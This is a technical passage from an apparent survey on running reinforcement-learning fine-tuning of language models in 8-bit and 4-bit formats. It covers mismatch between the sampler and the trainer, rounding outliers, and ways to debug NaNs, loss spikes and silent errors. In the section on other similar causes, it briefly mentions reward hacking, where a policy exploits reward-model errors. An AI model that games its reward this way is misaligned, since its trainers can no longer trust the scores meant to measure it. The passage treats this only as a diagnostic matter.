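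Fair Cast reduces the saving from sparse transfer because it changes 2 to 15 percent of the served weights per step. Gao and Gao estimate that sparse transfer would compress these weights 5 to 30 times less as a result. Some of the extra traffic is noise, because stochastic rounding can change a served weight even when its master weight has not changed. If the master weight stays halfway between two BF16 values, for example, the served weight changes with a probability of one half at every export.

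LoRA may keep the sampler current while transferring little data. Its additional weights are few and usually train at about ten times the normal learning rate, so Gao and Gao expect them to avoid most of the rounding if the sampler keeps them separate from the base model, though they did not test this. If a program merges the additional weights into a BF16 base model before each export, small changes would again be rounded away when added to much larger weights.

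## Running reinforcement learning in 8-bit and 4-bit formats

An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and recent graphics processors multiply 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast. But rounding can change a number in the 8-bit format E4M3 by about 6 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in BF16. Quantization, which means converting a model to such small formats, therefore tends to widen the gap between the sampler and the trainer. Nearly all the experiments below trained models on mathematics problems with rule-checked answers. The rounding errors should be about as large in RLHF, but these experiments do not show how they affect a policy trained with a learned reward.

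### Why the sampler comes first

Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found in *Jet-RL* that generation took more than 70 percent of the training time of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model once responses could exceed 8,000 tokens. For each token, the sampler has to read the model's weights and all the cached keys and values from memory. Storing these in fewer bits reduces the amount of data it has to read. The sampler also computes no gradients, which are often too small to represent in an 8-bit format.

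A sampler can hold three kinds of numbers in 8 bits:

- **Weights.** The program converts them once after each update.
- **Activations.** They change with every token, so the sampler converts them as it runs. When weights and activations both have 8 bits, the processor can use its faster 8-bit multiplication.
- **The attention cache.** It grows with each response, and halving its size lets the sampler work on more responses at once.

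In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) quantized all three but kept the embeddings, normalisation layers and output layer in higher precision. The output layer is especially sensitive. In *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, Zhang (2026) quantized this layer by mistake. The logits became NaN and the reward stayed at zero for all 20 steps, yet the program exited normally. In mixture-of-experts models, the router should also stay in 16 bits. Qiu and colleagues measured a larger mismatch with an 8-bit router than with a BF16 one, while an FP32 router improved little on BF16.

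An 8-bit key-value cache needs new scale factors after every update, because the keys and values change with the weights. Either the sampler measures their range again before it generates the next batch, or the trainer does so on recent prompts and responses. The trainer has no cache and computes attention from 16-bit values, so an 8-bit cache causes a mismatch between trainer and sampler even if their weights agree. In Zhang's runs with an 8-bit cache, a BF16 trainer and sampler started with a KL divergence of 0.0061 per token, compared with 0.0007 in runs with a 16-bit cache. The runs with an 8-bit cache also had different problems and longer responses, which probably explain part of the increase.

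### How one outlier erases its neighbours

Small formats have a narrow range, so a program first divides the numbers by a scale factor s. It chooses s so that the largest number in a group lands at or near the format's largest value, M:

s = max|x| / M,  stored value = round(x / s),  restored value = s × stored value.

Schemes differ mainly in how many numbers share a scale.

| Scheme | Numbers per scale | Format of the scale | Bits per number |
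|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, per tensor | The whole tensor | FP32 | 8 |
| FP8, block-wise | 128 × 128 weights or 128 activations | FP32 | 8 to 8.25 |
| MXFP8 | 32 | Power of two | 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | Power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | E4M3, plus one FP32 scale per tensor | 4.5 |

Multiplying by a power of two adds no rounding error, but the largest number in a block may then be as small as M/2. This matters little in 8 bits, but the two 4-bit schemes have much less range to spare because they can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign.

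For example, an NVFP4 block might contain 0.75, 0.1875, 0.10, 0.04 and twelve copies of 0.02. The outlier, 0.75, sets the scale at 0.75/6 = 0.125.

| Original | Divided by 0.125 | Stored | Restored | Restored if the block had no outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 | – |
| 0.1875 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.047 |
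| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |

All twelve copies of 0.02 become zero, although they add up to 0.24. In this format, any number smaller than 1/24 of the largest in its block rounds to zero. Small blocks limit this loss because an outlier affects only the numbers that share its scale.

MXFP8 would use a scale of 1/512 here and restore 0.02 as 0.0195. A number rounds to zero in MXFP8 only if it is more than 200,000 times smaller than the largest in its block. Outliers therefore cause other values in their block to round to zero mainly in 4-bit formats. In 8-bit formats, most of the error comes from rounding ordinary values to coarsely spaced numbers.

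### An 8-bit sampler with a 16-bit trainer

The simplest design quantizes the sampler and leaves the trainer unchanged. The two programs then use different weights and activations, and possibly different caches. This mismatch distorts the importance ratio or biases the gradient, depending on which program's probabilities are in the ratio's denominator. Truncated importance weights correct only part of the mismatch.

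Qiu and colleagues tested the design on competition mathematics with responses of up to 20,000 tokens. They used block-wise FP8, capped the importance weights at 2 and made one update per batch. Qwen3-8B-Base reached about the same accuracy as with a BF16 sampler, and generation was 10 to 20 percent faster. Without the importance weights, accuracy was noticeably lower. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, also matched its BF16 baseline and generated 30 to 50 percent faster. The paper refers to a reward model, but answers in this kind of task are normally checked by rules, so the result is probably not evidence about learned rewards.

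Xi and colleagues found the same general design unreliable. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on mathematics and science benchmarks. The last column gives results for their alternative, which uses 8-bit arithmetic in both programs.

| Model and training problems | Response limit | BF16 in both | 8-bit sampler only | 8-bit in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K and MATH | 8K | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
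| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K and MATH | 8K | 56.9 | Did not converge | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K and MATH | 16K | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K and MATH | 8K | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K and MATH | 16K | 64.0 | Did not converge | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DeepMATH | 16K | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

They attribute the failures to small errors that build up over long responses and to hard tasks on which the model is unsure of its next token. Both explanations are plausible, since rounding errors affect uncertain tokens most. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B failed with the 8K limit but not with the 16K limit.

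The two teams' results for Qwen3-8B-Base also differ sharply. One likely reason is the importance weights, which Xi and colleagues do not mention for their 8-bit sampler runs. Pairing an 8-bit sampler with a 16-bit trainer can work, but it seems fragile without a correction.

### The same 8-bit arithmetic in both programs

Xi and colleagues use the same block-wise FP8 scheme for the forward pass in the trainer and the sampler. The trainer also multiplies 8-bit numbers in the backward pass, but passes gradients between layers in BF16 to avoid underflow. All their runs converged. The Llama run beat its BF16 baseline, and the others finished 0.9 to 3.0 points below their BF16 baselines. A complete training step for an 8-billion-parameter model on H100 processors was 1.16 times as fast as in BF16.

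This design still leaves a mismatch. Zhang measured it with Qwen3-8B on grade-school mathematics, keeping the weights fixed and changing only the formats. The last column converts the KL divergence into the factor by which the two programs' probabilities for a 500-token response would typically differ.

| Trainer | Sampler | KL per token | Factor over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 0.00072 | 1.4 |
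| MXFP8 | BF16 | 0.00812 | 58 |
| MXFP8 | MXFP8 in about half of the linear weights | 0.00726 | 38 |
| MXFP8 | MXFP8 in all linear layers | 0.00682 | 30 |

The last column matters most for RLHF. A 500-token reply in MXFP8 has roughly the same mismatch as that estimated from Ke and colleagues' figures for a 5,600-token solution in BF16.

Matching the formats removed only 16 percent of the divergence, even though the trainer and sampler had byte-for-byte identical 8-bit weights in every layer that Zhang compared. The rest probably comes from activations. Both programs round them by the same rule, but the activations already differ slightly before rounding because of the surrounding 16-bit operations. If the trainer computes 1.062 and the sampler 1.063, a difference of 0.1 percent, E4M3 rounds them to 1 and 1.125, a difference of 12.5 percent.

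By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a 16 percent reduction corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.58, just above the 0.5 at which matching begins to help. Zhang cites a similar finding from *QUADS* (2026), a study of NVFP4 training for mixture-of-experts models. *QUADS* reports that a shared rounding procedure can align the weights, and that activation errors then cause most of the remaining instability.

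Two programs that both use "FP8" can still round differently. On NVIDIA's B200 processors, one block-wise setup required power-of-two scales in the trainer but used FP32 scales in the sampler. In the block worked out above, a weight of 0.02 stored in 8 bits would become 0.0195 in the trainer and 0.0201 in the sampler. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, this setup had a KL divergence of 0.0092 per token at the first step, twice that of matched MXFP8. The two setups also rounded activations differently, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

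When the trainer used per-tensor scaling and the sampler used BF16, the divergence tripled within 32 steps in one group of runs. It stayed nearly flat when the trainer and sampler both used MXFP8. Zhang suspects that growing activation outliers made the shared scale too coarse, but did not measure the activations. E4M3 keeps its full precision down to about 1/28,000 of the largest value, so the outliers would have to be extreme to have this effect.

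### When 8-bit training is slower

Converting numbers to MXFP8 adds work for each micro-batch, the part of a batch that the trainer processes at once. In Zhang's runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, the extra work took about 51.5 milliseconds per micro-batch, mostly because the graphics processor had to wait for instructions from the host computer. Faster multiplication saved about 11.4 microseconds per token. MXFP8 therefore pays off only when a micro-batch contains more than

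0.0515 / 0.0000114 ≈ 4,500 tokens.

A trainer working on 500-token responses would need at least nine of them in each micro-batch. MXFP8 made the whole training step 5 percent slower than BF16 with short responses and 6 percent faster with long ones. On the mixture-of-experts model, the step was 11 percent faster and generation was 24 percent faster. But peak memory for training that model rose from 60 to 75 gibibytes, because the trainer stored 8-bit copies of the weights alongside the 16-bit ones.

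Scale factors can also make a weight update go wrong. Many samplers rearrange the scales to suit a particular kernel when they load a model. If a later update replaces the weights but not the rearranged scales, the sampler multiplies new weights by old scales. In one of Zhang's runs, this reduced accuracy to zero without stopping the program.

All of these runs used one random seed and lasted at most 60 steps. They are good evidence about mismatch and speed, but too short to compare the quality of the final models.

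### A trainer that imitates the sampler

A trainer can also copy the sampler's rounding in its forward pass and keep higher precision for the gradients, as *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. According to Ke and colleagues, *QaRL* aligns the low-bit matrix multiplications in the trainer's forward pass with those in the sampler, and adds importance weights and a modified policy objective. The importance weights remain useful because the trainer and sampler can still differ in their kernels, order of addition and attention cache.

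This design moves much of the distortion from the probabilities to the gradient. It usually relies on a straight-through estimator, as Fair Cast does. In the 4-bit example above, where a master weight of 0.10 became 0.125, the trainer would compute the gradient at 0.125 and apply it to 0.10. This approximation works well when rounding errors are small but gets worse as the format gets coarser.

Many updates also take longer to reach the sampler. E4M3 values are 16 times as far apart as BF16 values, so a master weight has to move 16 times as far before its 8-bit copy changes. Zhang found that 14 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ changed 5.8 percent of the BF16 weights but only 0.84 percent of the 8-bit ones. This delay affects every design that serves 8-bit copies of trained weights, including those that match the trainer's arithmetic exactly.

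### Does quantization noise help exploration?

*QeRL* (2025) argues that rounding noise can be useful. Its method stores the frozen base model in NVFP4 and trains BF16 LoRA weights on top. The rounding errors disturb the logits and flatten the token probabilities, which raises the policy's entropy. The policy then samples more varied responses and may find better ones. Because the frozen model's rounding errors never change, the method also adds random noise, which it reduces as training proceeds.

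The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics, in percent, for two Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO and LoRA.

| Format of the frozen weights | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 61.2 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 88.1 |
| NF4 | 57.5 | 76.1 | 70.5 | 85.0 |
| MXFP4 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 86.4 |
| NVFP4 | 59.4 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 88.5 |
| NVFP4 with added noise | – | 83.7 | – | 90.8 |

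These figures do not support the claim in *QeRL* that 4-bit models consistently outperformed 16-bit ones. Without added noise, only NVFP4 beat BF16, and its lead on the larger model was 0.4 points. NF4 and MXFP4 also add rounding noise, yet they tied with BF16 or did worse. Something specific to NVFP4 may explain its result on the 3-billion-parameter model, or noise may help only within a narrow range.

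The evidence for the random noise is somewhat stronger. On harder problems, the noise raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 41.4 to 45.6, compared with 42.2 for BF16, although it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 37.0 to 36.4. The main comparisons do not include a BF16 model with the same noise added, so they cannot show whether quantization contributes anything beyond saving memory. Another useful control would be a BF16 model with its sampling temperature raised until its entropy matched the quantized model's.

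Other experiments give conflicting results on how quantization affects entropy. In Zhang's runs on grade-school mathematics, entropy fell by 49 percent with BF16 and by only 4 percent with MXFP8 in both programs. But the MXFP8 policy did not start with the higher entropy that *QeRL* would predict, and its final accuracy was too close to BF16's to rank the two. On harder problems, entropy fell faster with per-tensor FP8 than with BF16, even though per-tensor FP8's rounding errors were about as large as MXFP8's. Zhang also cites work on FP8 training that treats sudden increases in entropy as a problem to fix.

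*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) ran GRPO with an NVFP4 trainer and a BF16 or FP8 sampler. All runs reached a reward of about 0.95, the same as BF16. Entropy fell as usual without importance weights but rose sharply after step 60 with token-level weights, so the weights caused the rise, not 4-bit rounding alone. The runs also show that a mismatch between trainer and sampler does not always cause collapse, though their responses averaged only about 400 tokens, which gave errors few tokens over which to build up.

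*QeRL* is consistent with the evidence that mismatch is harmful, because its sampler and trainer share the same 4-bit weights. The trainer therefore computes gradients for the policy as changed by the noise. In the runs that collapsed with an 8-bit sampler, the trainer computed gradients for a policy without the sampler's noise. But the experiments also differ in response length and in how many weights they train, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sharing the noise.

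Gao and Gao come closest to isolating the effect of rounding noise. Their 16-bit runs with random rounding broke down when only the sampler had the noise and were generally stable when the trainer shared it. In the stable runs, the objective was in effect the expected reward averaged over the random roundings. These results support the view that unshared noise destabilizes training, but they do not show that shared noise improves exploration, because random rounding also delivered updates to the sampler sooner.

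To settle the question, an experiment would need to vary both the amount of noise and whether the trainer shares it, with everything else fixed. None of these studies does that in 4 or 8 bits. In RLHF, more exploration also gives the policy more chances to find text that the reward model overrates, because the responses are more varied. This risk is mostly absent in mathematics tasks where rules check the answers.

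### Use in large training runs

Software for low-bit reinforcement learning is now widely available. Xi and colleagues list verl, SLIME, NeMo-RL and OpenRLHF as frameworks that combine an 8-bit sampler with a BF16 trainer. Zhang describes newer software, including Miles and SkyRL, that uses low-bit formats in both the sampler and the trainer. In SkyRL, the sampler's and trainer's 8-bit weights differed by an average of 3.8 percent when each quantized them separately. Sending the trainer's 8-bit weights directly to the sampler removed that difference, but the log-probability of each token still differed by 0.02 to 0.03.

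Framework support does not show that a laboratory used these formats to train a released model. Qiu and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, call their system production-ready, but they tested it on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The largest run that Zhang discusses comes from the technical report on A.X K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion parameters. The team paired an MXFP8 trainer with a block-wise FP8 sampler, and the reward collapsed despite truncated importance weights. The two formats use different scales, so the failure is consistent with Zhang's measurements, but a single run can't establish the cause.

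Hardware also limits 4-bit training. *QeRL* reports training a 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, using a kernel that reads NVFP4 weights directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, reports that vLLM's own NVFP4 kernel works only on the newer Blackwell processors. On an H100, vLLM converts the weights back to BF16 as it loads them, so they take about 64 gigabytes, with no memory saving. The book reports that training with NF4 instead matched BF16 on five benchmarks at 32 billion parameters. This result supports using 4-bit LoRA training to save memory, but it shows no gain in accuracy from the extra noise.

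## Diagnosing loss spikes, NaN values and silent errors

A numerical fault in RLHF often produces symptoms in a different part of training from its cause. An importance ratio that overflows at a padding position may first appear as a NaN gradient norm, and weight updates lost to rounding may appear only as a reward that stops rising. The maintainers of slime, the training framework behind the GLM-5 models, warn that bugs in reinforcement learning are "often silent". A good way to find such a bug is to save a single training step, reproduce the failure on it, and then change the number format of one part at a time. These tests work equally well whether the reward comes from a learned model or a rule-based check.

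### What the first step should look like

Faults are easiest to see before the first update, when several quantities have known values. vLLM's *Debugging*, a guide to the training framework vime, recommends checking at this point that the policy and the reference model give exactly equal log-probabilities, and therefore a KL divergence of zero. If the log-probabilities differ, the usual cause is a kernel that does not always add numbers in the same order.

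A guide from redai-infra uses the model's first responses to narrow down the cause. Garbled text at step 1 suggests a fault in loading or converting the weights. If the text starts out normal and gets worse later, the guide recommends checking the reward computation and the training settings. A growing mismatch between sampler and trainer can produce the same pattern, so it is also worth checking.

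The loss is a poor guide to whether a run is working correctly. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user reports a loss of zero throughout training, even though the reward and the gradient norm were not zero. GRPO can produce this result when nothing is wrong. With one update per batch, every ratio is 1, and the advantages in a group sum to zero. If the program first averages over the tokens in each response, the loss is therefore zero, but its gradient usually is not.

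### Save the failing step

A useful record contains:

- the master weights, the served copy and the optimizer state from before the update
- the tokens, masks, token positions, raw rewards and sampler log-probabilities
- the random state of every machine, the division into micro-batches, any loss scale and the software versions

Keeping data from the last few steps helps because a NaN that enters the weights at step 500 may not appear in the loss until step 501. vime can save generated responses and later run the trainer on them without starting the sampler.

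The next task is to replay the step without changing anything. If the failure does not return, the replay probably differs from the original in its batch shape, random state or order of addition. MindSpore's *Large Model Precision Optimization Guide* recommends aligning the settings and weights, fixing the random state and turning on deterministic kernels before investigating further.

### Find the first non-finite value

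If the saved weights already contain a NaN, the fault occurred at an earlier step. Otherwise, the program should check its results in the order it computes them: embeddings, layer outputs, logits, log-probabilities, ratios, KL terms and loss. The check should allow minus infinity at masked positions, where it is correct.

The backward pass runs from the loss towards the embeddings, so the first bad gradient is the one closest to the loss. If all forward values are finite, the likely cause is an operation with an infinite derivative, such as a square root at zero. PyTorch's anomaly detection stops at the first backward operation that returns NaN and identifies the corresponding forward operation. It does not stop at infinities, which need a separate check.

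This search must come before gradient clipping, which multiplies every gradient by the allowed norm divided by the actual norm. If the norm is NaN, clipping makes every gradient in the model NaN, which hides where the fault is. If the norm is infinite, clipping sets all the finite gradients to zero.

verl includes a tool that records values during reward scoring, log-probability calculation and policy updates, then compares them between runs. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it lengthened a step from about 17 seconds to between 49 and 67 seconds in its lighter mode and to more than 160 in its detailed mode. It is therefore practical only for a few selected steps, and it does not cover the sampler's generation.

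### Replay the step in FP32

The first replay should convert the sampler's BF16 weights to FP32 and run all the arithmetic in FP32, which changes the arithmetic but not the weights. A second replay with the FP32 master weights shows whether rounding the weights to BF16 matters. Some processors can multiply FP32 matrices in TF32, which has only 10 fraction bits, so this option must be off.

If a NaN disappears when the same step is rerun in FP32, limited range or rounding caused it. If it remains, the cause is more likely an undefined operation, such as softmax over a fully masked row. A loss spike that has the same size and gradient in FP32 did not come from rounding in that step, although earlier rounding errors may have moved the weights to where spikes occur.

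The replay must use the real loss. Without PPO's clipping, Hugging Face first found a cosine similarity above 0.95 between the gradients from its failing run and those from a clean calculation (1 means the same direction). The similarity fell to about 0.55 when the comparison included clipping, the operation that caused the failure.

Switching to FP32 serves here as a diagnostic test, but it may not fix the problem. Hugging Face's model failed to learn when only the trainer used FP32.

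### Compare the sampler and the trainer

This test pauses training, copies the weights to the sampler, generates a batch and has the trainer score the same tokens. The weights must match bit for bit, and both programs must use the same temperature and token positions.

verl's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends this comparison when the gradient norm keeps rising. The average difference in token probability should normally be below 0.005, and a value above 0.01 indicates a precision problem in the sampler. The page traces one such problem, which affected long texts, to the attention bug in vLLM that Unsloth also describes. Turning off an optimisation called cascade attention avoided it.

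A small average difference in probability can hide large relative errors on rare tokens. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.002 and the trainer gives it 0.001, the difference is only 0.001, but the ratio is 0.5. The average and largest differences in log-probability, grouped by token probability, are therefore also worth recording.

### Restore low precision one part at a time

Once an FP32 version works, engineers can switch its parts back to 16 bits one by one: the output layer, attention, the reward model's score head, the stored log-probabilities, the ratio and the weights. The part that brings back the failure is the most likely cause.

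The reverse test starts from the failing version and raises only the suspected part to FP32. Both tests are useful because errors can offset one another, as the SwiGLU errors may have done in Ke and colleagues' experiments.

A failure that develops over hundreds of steps will not appear in a single batch, so testing for it requires runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ in one part, preferably with several random seeds.

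### Symptoms and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden NaN | Overflow, a fully masked row, or NaN already in the weights | Find the first non-finite value and repeat the step in FP32 | Repair the operation and reload the last finite weights |
| Loss spike with finite gradients | A few extreme ratios or KL terms, or an unusually large policy change | Rank tokens by their share of the loss, then replay in FP32 | Repair the faulty tokens; if FP32 gives the same spike, try a lower learning rate |
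| Clipping before the policy has moved | Different formats or kernels, or old responses | Recompute the ratio in the sampler's format at identical weights | Use the same format in both programs |
| Ratio mean away from 1 at the first step | Rounded stored values, misaligned tokens, or different sampling settings | Compare individual tokens and the signs of their errors | Store the values in FP32, or correct the alignment or settings |
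| KL penalty above zero for identical models | Different formats, kernels or batches, or active dropout | Run one model through both calculations | Use the same code, format and batches for both |
| Uniform rewards with large advantages | Normalisation that magnifies rounding differences or other tiny differences | Rescore in FP32 and record the spread before dividing | Set a minimum spread |
| Reward stalls while weights change | Updates that never reach the served copy, clipping caused by rounding, or an uninformative reward | Count changed served weights and clipped tokens, and test the reward separately | Keep FP32 master weights and match the formats; if the served copy still lags, test unbiased rounding |

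Occasional overflows are normal when FP16 training adjusts its loss scale, but MindStudio's *train debug guide* treats overflows and NaNs as a fault when they occur more often than on a trusted reference system.

Detecting loss spikes also requires a threshold. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on pretraining a language model, compares each loss with the median of recent steps and flags it if its robust z-score exceeds 5. The team trained through a narrow spike but returned to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. In GRPO, this rule is probably more useful for the gradient norm than for the loss, because the loss can stay near zero.

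Making the sampler and the trainer agree exactly is sometimes impractical. In mathematics runs with rule-checked answers, Zhong and colleagues came close to the results of exact agreement by truncating token weights and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch. Rejection worked better when it counted only the mismatch between the two programs and ignored changes in the policy. The right thresholds are hard to choose without a run in which the two programs agree exactly for comparison.

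### Metrics that stay normal

The table lists a common metric that can look healthy while each training signal is wrong.

| Signal | What distorts it | What can stay normal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rounded scores, batch-shape noise, or a score read from the wrong token | Average reward |
| Advantage | Division by a tiny standard deviation | Mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 within each group |
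| Ratio | Mismatch between sampler and trainer | Ratio mean, if the trainer recomputes the denominator |
| KL penalty | Rounding noise, or a clamp that hides large gaps | Clamped average |
| Entropy | Rounded logits, or tokens from a mismatched sampler | Reward and gradient norm |
| Weight update | Rounding in the served copy, or Adam's stabilising constant | Gradient norm before Adam's division |

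Zhong and colleagues measured how long such a fault can go unnoticed. In a GRPO run with recomputed denominators, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, but the estimated KL divergence from the old policy stayed close to that of their stable run over the first 700 steps. When the ratio used the sampler's recorded probabilities instead, the KL estimates rose noticeably, but the loss did not spike comparably as the reward fell.

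A more sensitive measure in the first run was

C = −(r_t − 1)A_t,

averaged separately over tokens with positive and negative advantages. It has the same gradient as the unclipped PPO loss but is zero when the ratio is 1. Zhong and colleagues computed it once with the sampler's probability in the denominator and once with the trainer's. The two versions agreed when the programs used identical arithmetic. With vLLM they separated, and the shift was larger for tokens with negative advantages. Logging this measure requires both sets of log-probabilities.

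### Rounded values in verl-omni

In verl-omni, a framework for reinforcement learning on image generators and similar models, a small rounding error in stored values caused clipping before any learning had taken place. These generators turn noise into an image step by step. The sampler calculated each step's log-probability from FP32 image values but stored those values in BF16. The trainer then recomputed the log-probability in FP32 from the rounded values. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* reports that the mean ratio at training step 1 was about 0.99996 and that all the clipping was on the lower side.

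The direction of the error follows from the formula for Gaussian noise. If the sampler draws a value x with mean m and standard deviation s, the log-probability is −(x − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant. Rounding x by an amount e changes it by

−[2(x − m)e + e²]/(2s²).

The first term in the brackets can have either sign and averages to nearly zero, but e² is never negative. verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)* notes that the framework averages the log-probability over all the values in an image. This averaging cancels most of the random part and leaves a small negative bias. Clipping at ratios this close to 1 also means the clipping interval is much narrower than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2.

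Clipping on the lower side affects only negative advantages, so the fault weakened the signal to avoid bad samples but not the signal to repeat good ones.

The correction keeps the stored values in FP32. The first two columns of results use the sampler's recorded log-probabilities as the denominator, while the third uses log-probabilities that the trainer recomputed.

| Measure | Before the correction | After the correction | Recomputed denominator |
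|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.000036 | 0.000033 | 0.000001 |
| Samples clipped | 12% | 9% | 1% |

BF16 storage was therefore a fault, but it accounted for only about a quarter of the clipping. verl-omni attributes the remaining KL divergence to different attention kernels in vLLM and PyTorch, which it calls unavoidable with two engines. Recomputing the denominator would have hidden the storage fault, because the numerator and denominator would then have used the same rounded values.

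Text tokens are whole numbers, so this exact fault cannot affect them. Storing their log-probabilities in BF16 can still distort the ratio, but the errors can push it either above or below 1.

### The GSPO run that stopped updating

Qi and colleagues briefly report a run with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios. They trained in BF16 with verl on the 1,460 mathematics problems from their sanity test, using rules to check the answers. After 1,200 steps the gradient norm became NaN, which stopped all further updates.

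The halt is consistent with verl's code. In *dp actor*, a published copy of the program that updates the policy, the trainer clips the gradients and then skips the update if their norm is not finite. A single bad batch would cause only one skipped update. The halt was permanent, so every later batch must have failed too, probably because of a problem in the weights or other state that carried over between batches.

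Ordinary overflow of the importance ratio is an unlikely explanation. GSPO averages the log-ratios over the whole response, and that average would have to exceed 88.7 for the ratio to overflow in FP32. An infinite log-probability, an empty response or a NaN already in the weights could each produce the same result, and Qi and colleagues do not identify the cause.

The run therefore does not show that GSPO is numerically unsafe, that BF16 caused the NaN or that FP16 would have prevented it. Checking the last saved weights and replaying the first failed batch would help narrow down the cause. Any results after the halt come from a frozen policy, so a flat reward curve from that point would not be evidence of stable training.

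### Other causes that look similar

In reward hacking, or over-optimisation, the reward usually keeps rising while human ratings or results on a separate evaluation get worse. If rescoring the same responses in FP32 gives nearly the same high scores, rounding in the reward model is not the cause. If the scores drop substantially, the policy may be exploiting a numerical error, in which case the failure is both reward hacking and a precision problem.

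Stale data comes from a sampler that uses older weights than the trainer. Its effect should disappear if the sampler receives new weights before every update, while a numerical mismatch remains even when the weights are identical. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding by Marek and Ryabinin that corrections for stale data, such as PPO's clipping, fail against numerical mismatch.

*Beyond Precision* found that lowering the learning rate can also suppress the mismatch, which makes an excessive learning rate harder to distinguish from a numerical fault. A better test starts four runs from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of learning rate (original or lower) and arithmetic (ordinary or exactly matched). If exact matching stabilises training at the original rate, the mismatch was a necessary part of the failure. If both runs at the original rate fail and both at the lower rate succeed,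 the learning rate is the more likely cause.

Some failures that look numerical come from ordinary bugs. verl-omni describes a run that added noise at different stages for different images from the same prompt. This changed the images' scores for reasons unrelated to the policy, and training collapsed after 28 steps. When all the images on a processor received noise at the same stages, the run continued past 181 steps. The reward was PickScore, a model trained on human preferences between images.

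A precision fault can also look like slow learning. Some image models keep sensitive layers in FP32, but a program may convert the whole model to BF16 when loading it. Generation steps 500 and 501 then round to the same number, and some position signals can be wrong by as much as 2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training continues without a NaN, but the model learns less, so it is worth checking the format of every layer after loading.

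### Safeguards that hide the fault

Gradient clipping limits the size of an update but keeps its direction. Suppose one faulty token contributes a gradient of norm 100, and the rest of the batch contributes a gradient of norm 1 at right angles to it. Clipping the total to 1 shrinks the useful part to about 0.01, so almost all of the update comes from the faulty token. A dashboard that plots only the clipped norm shows a normal-looking value of 1, so the program should also log the norm before clipping.

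Skipping a batch with a non-finite gradient protects the weights, but repeated skips can change what the model learns. If long responses or rare tokens cause most of the failures, training gradually excludes them. A trainer should save the first skipped batch, count the skips and stop after several in a row.

Replacing NaN values can turn an obvious error into a plausible number. In the PyTorch forum thread *How can we skip a step with NaN loss in the training_step*, one reply suggests applying `nan_to_num` after every layer but also advises finding the underlying bug. By default, this function replaces NaN with zero. A log-probability of zero means a probability of 1, so a token with a NaN log-probability would appear certain. If the other responses in a group score around −5, replacing a NaN reward with zero gives the broken response the highest reward. Setting a NaN gradient to zero may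 not stop its weight from moving, because Adam still uses the average of earlier gradients.

Rejecting samples with a large mismatch can also shrink the gradient without warning. verl-omni sets the loss of a rejected sample to zero but still counts the sample in the average, so rejecting 20 percent of a batch reduces the gradient by roughly 20 percent. Its documentation treats a rejection rate consistently above 5 percent as a sign that the sampler is drifting too far, and suggests widening the limits if the rate stays above 10 percent. Wider limits restore the gradient's size but readmit samples with a larger mismatch, so it makes sense to compare the sampler and the trainer before widening them.
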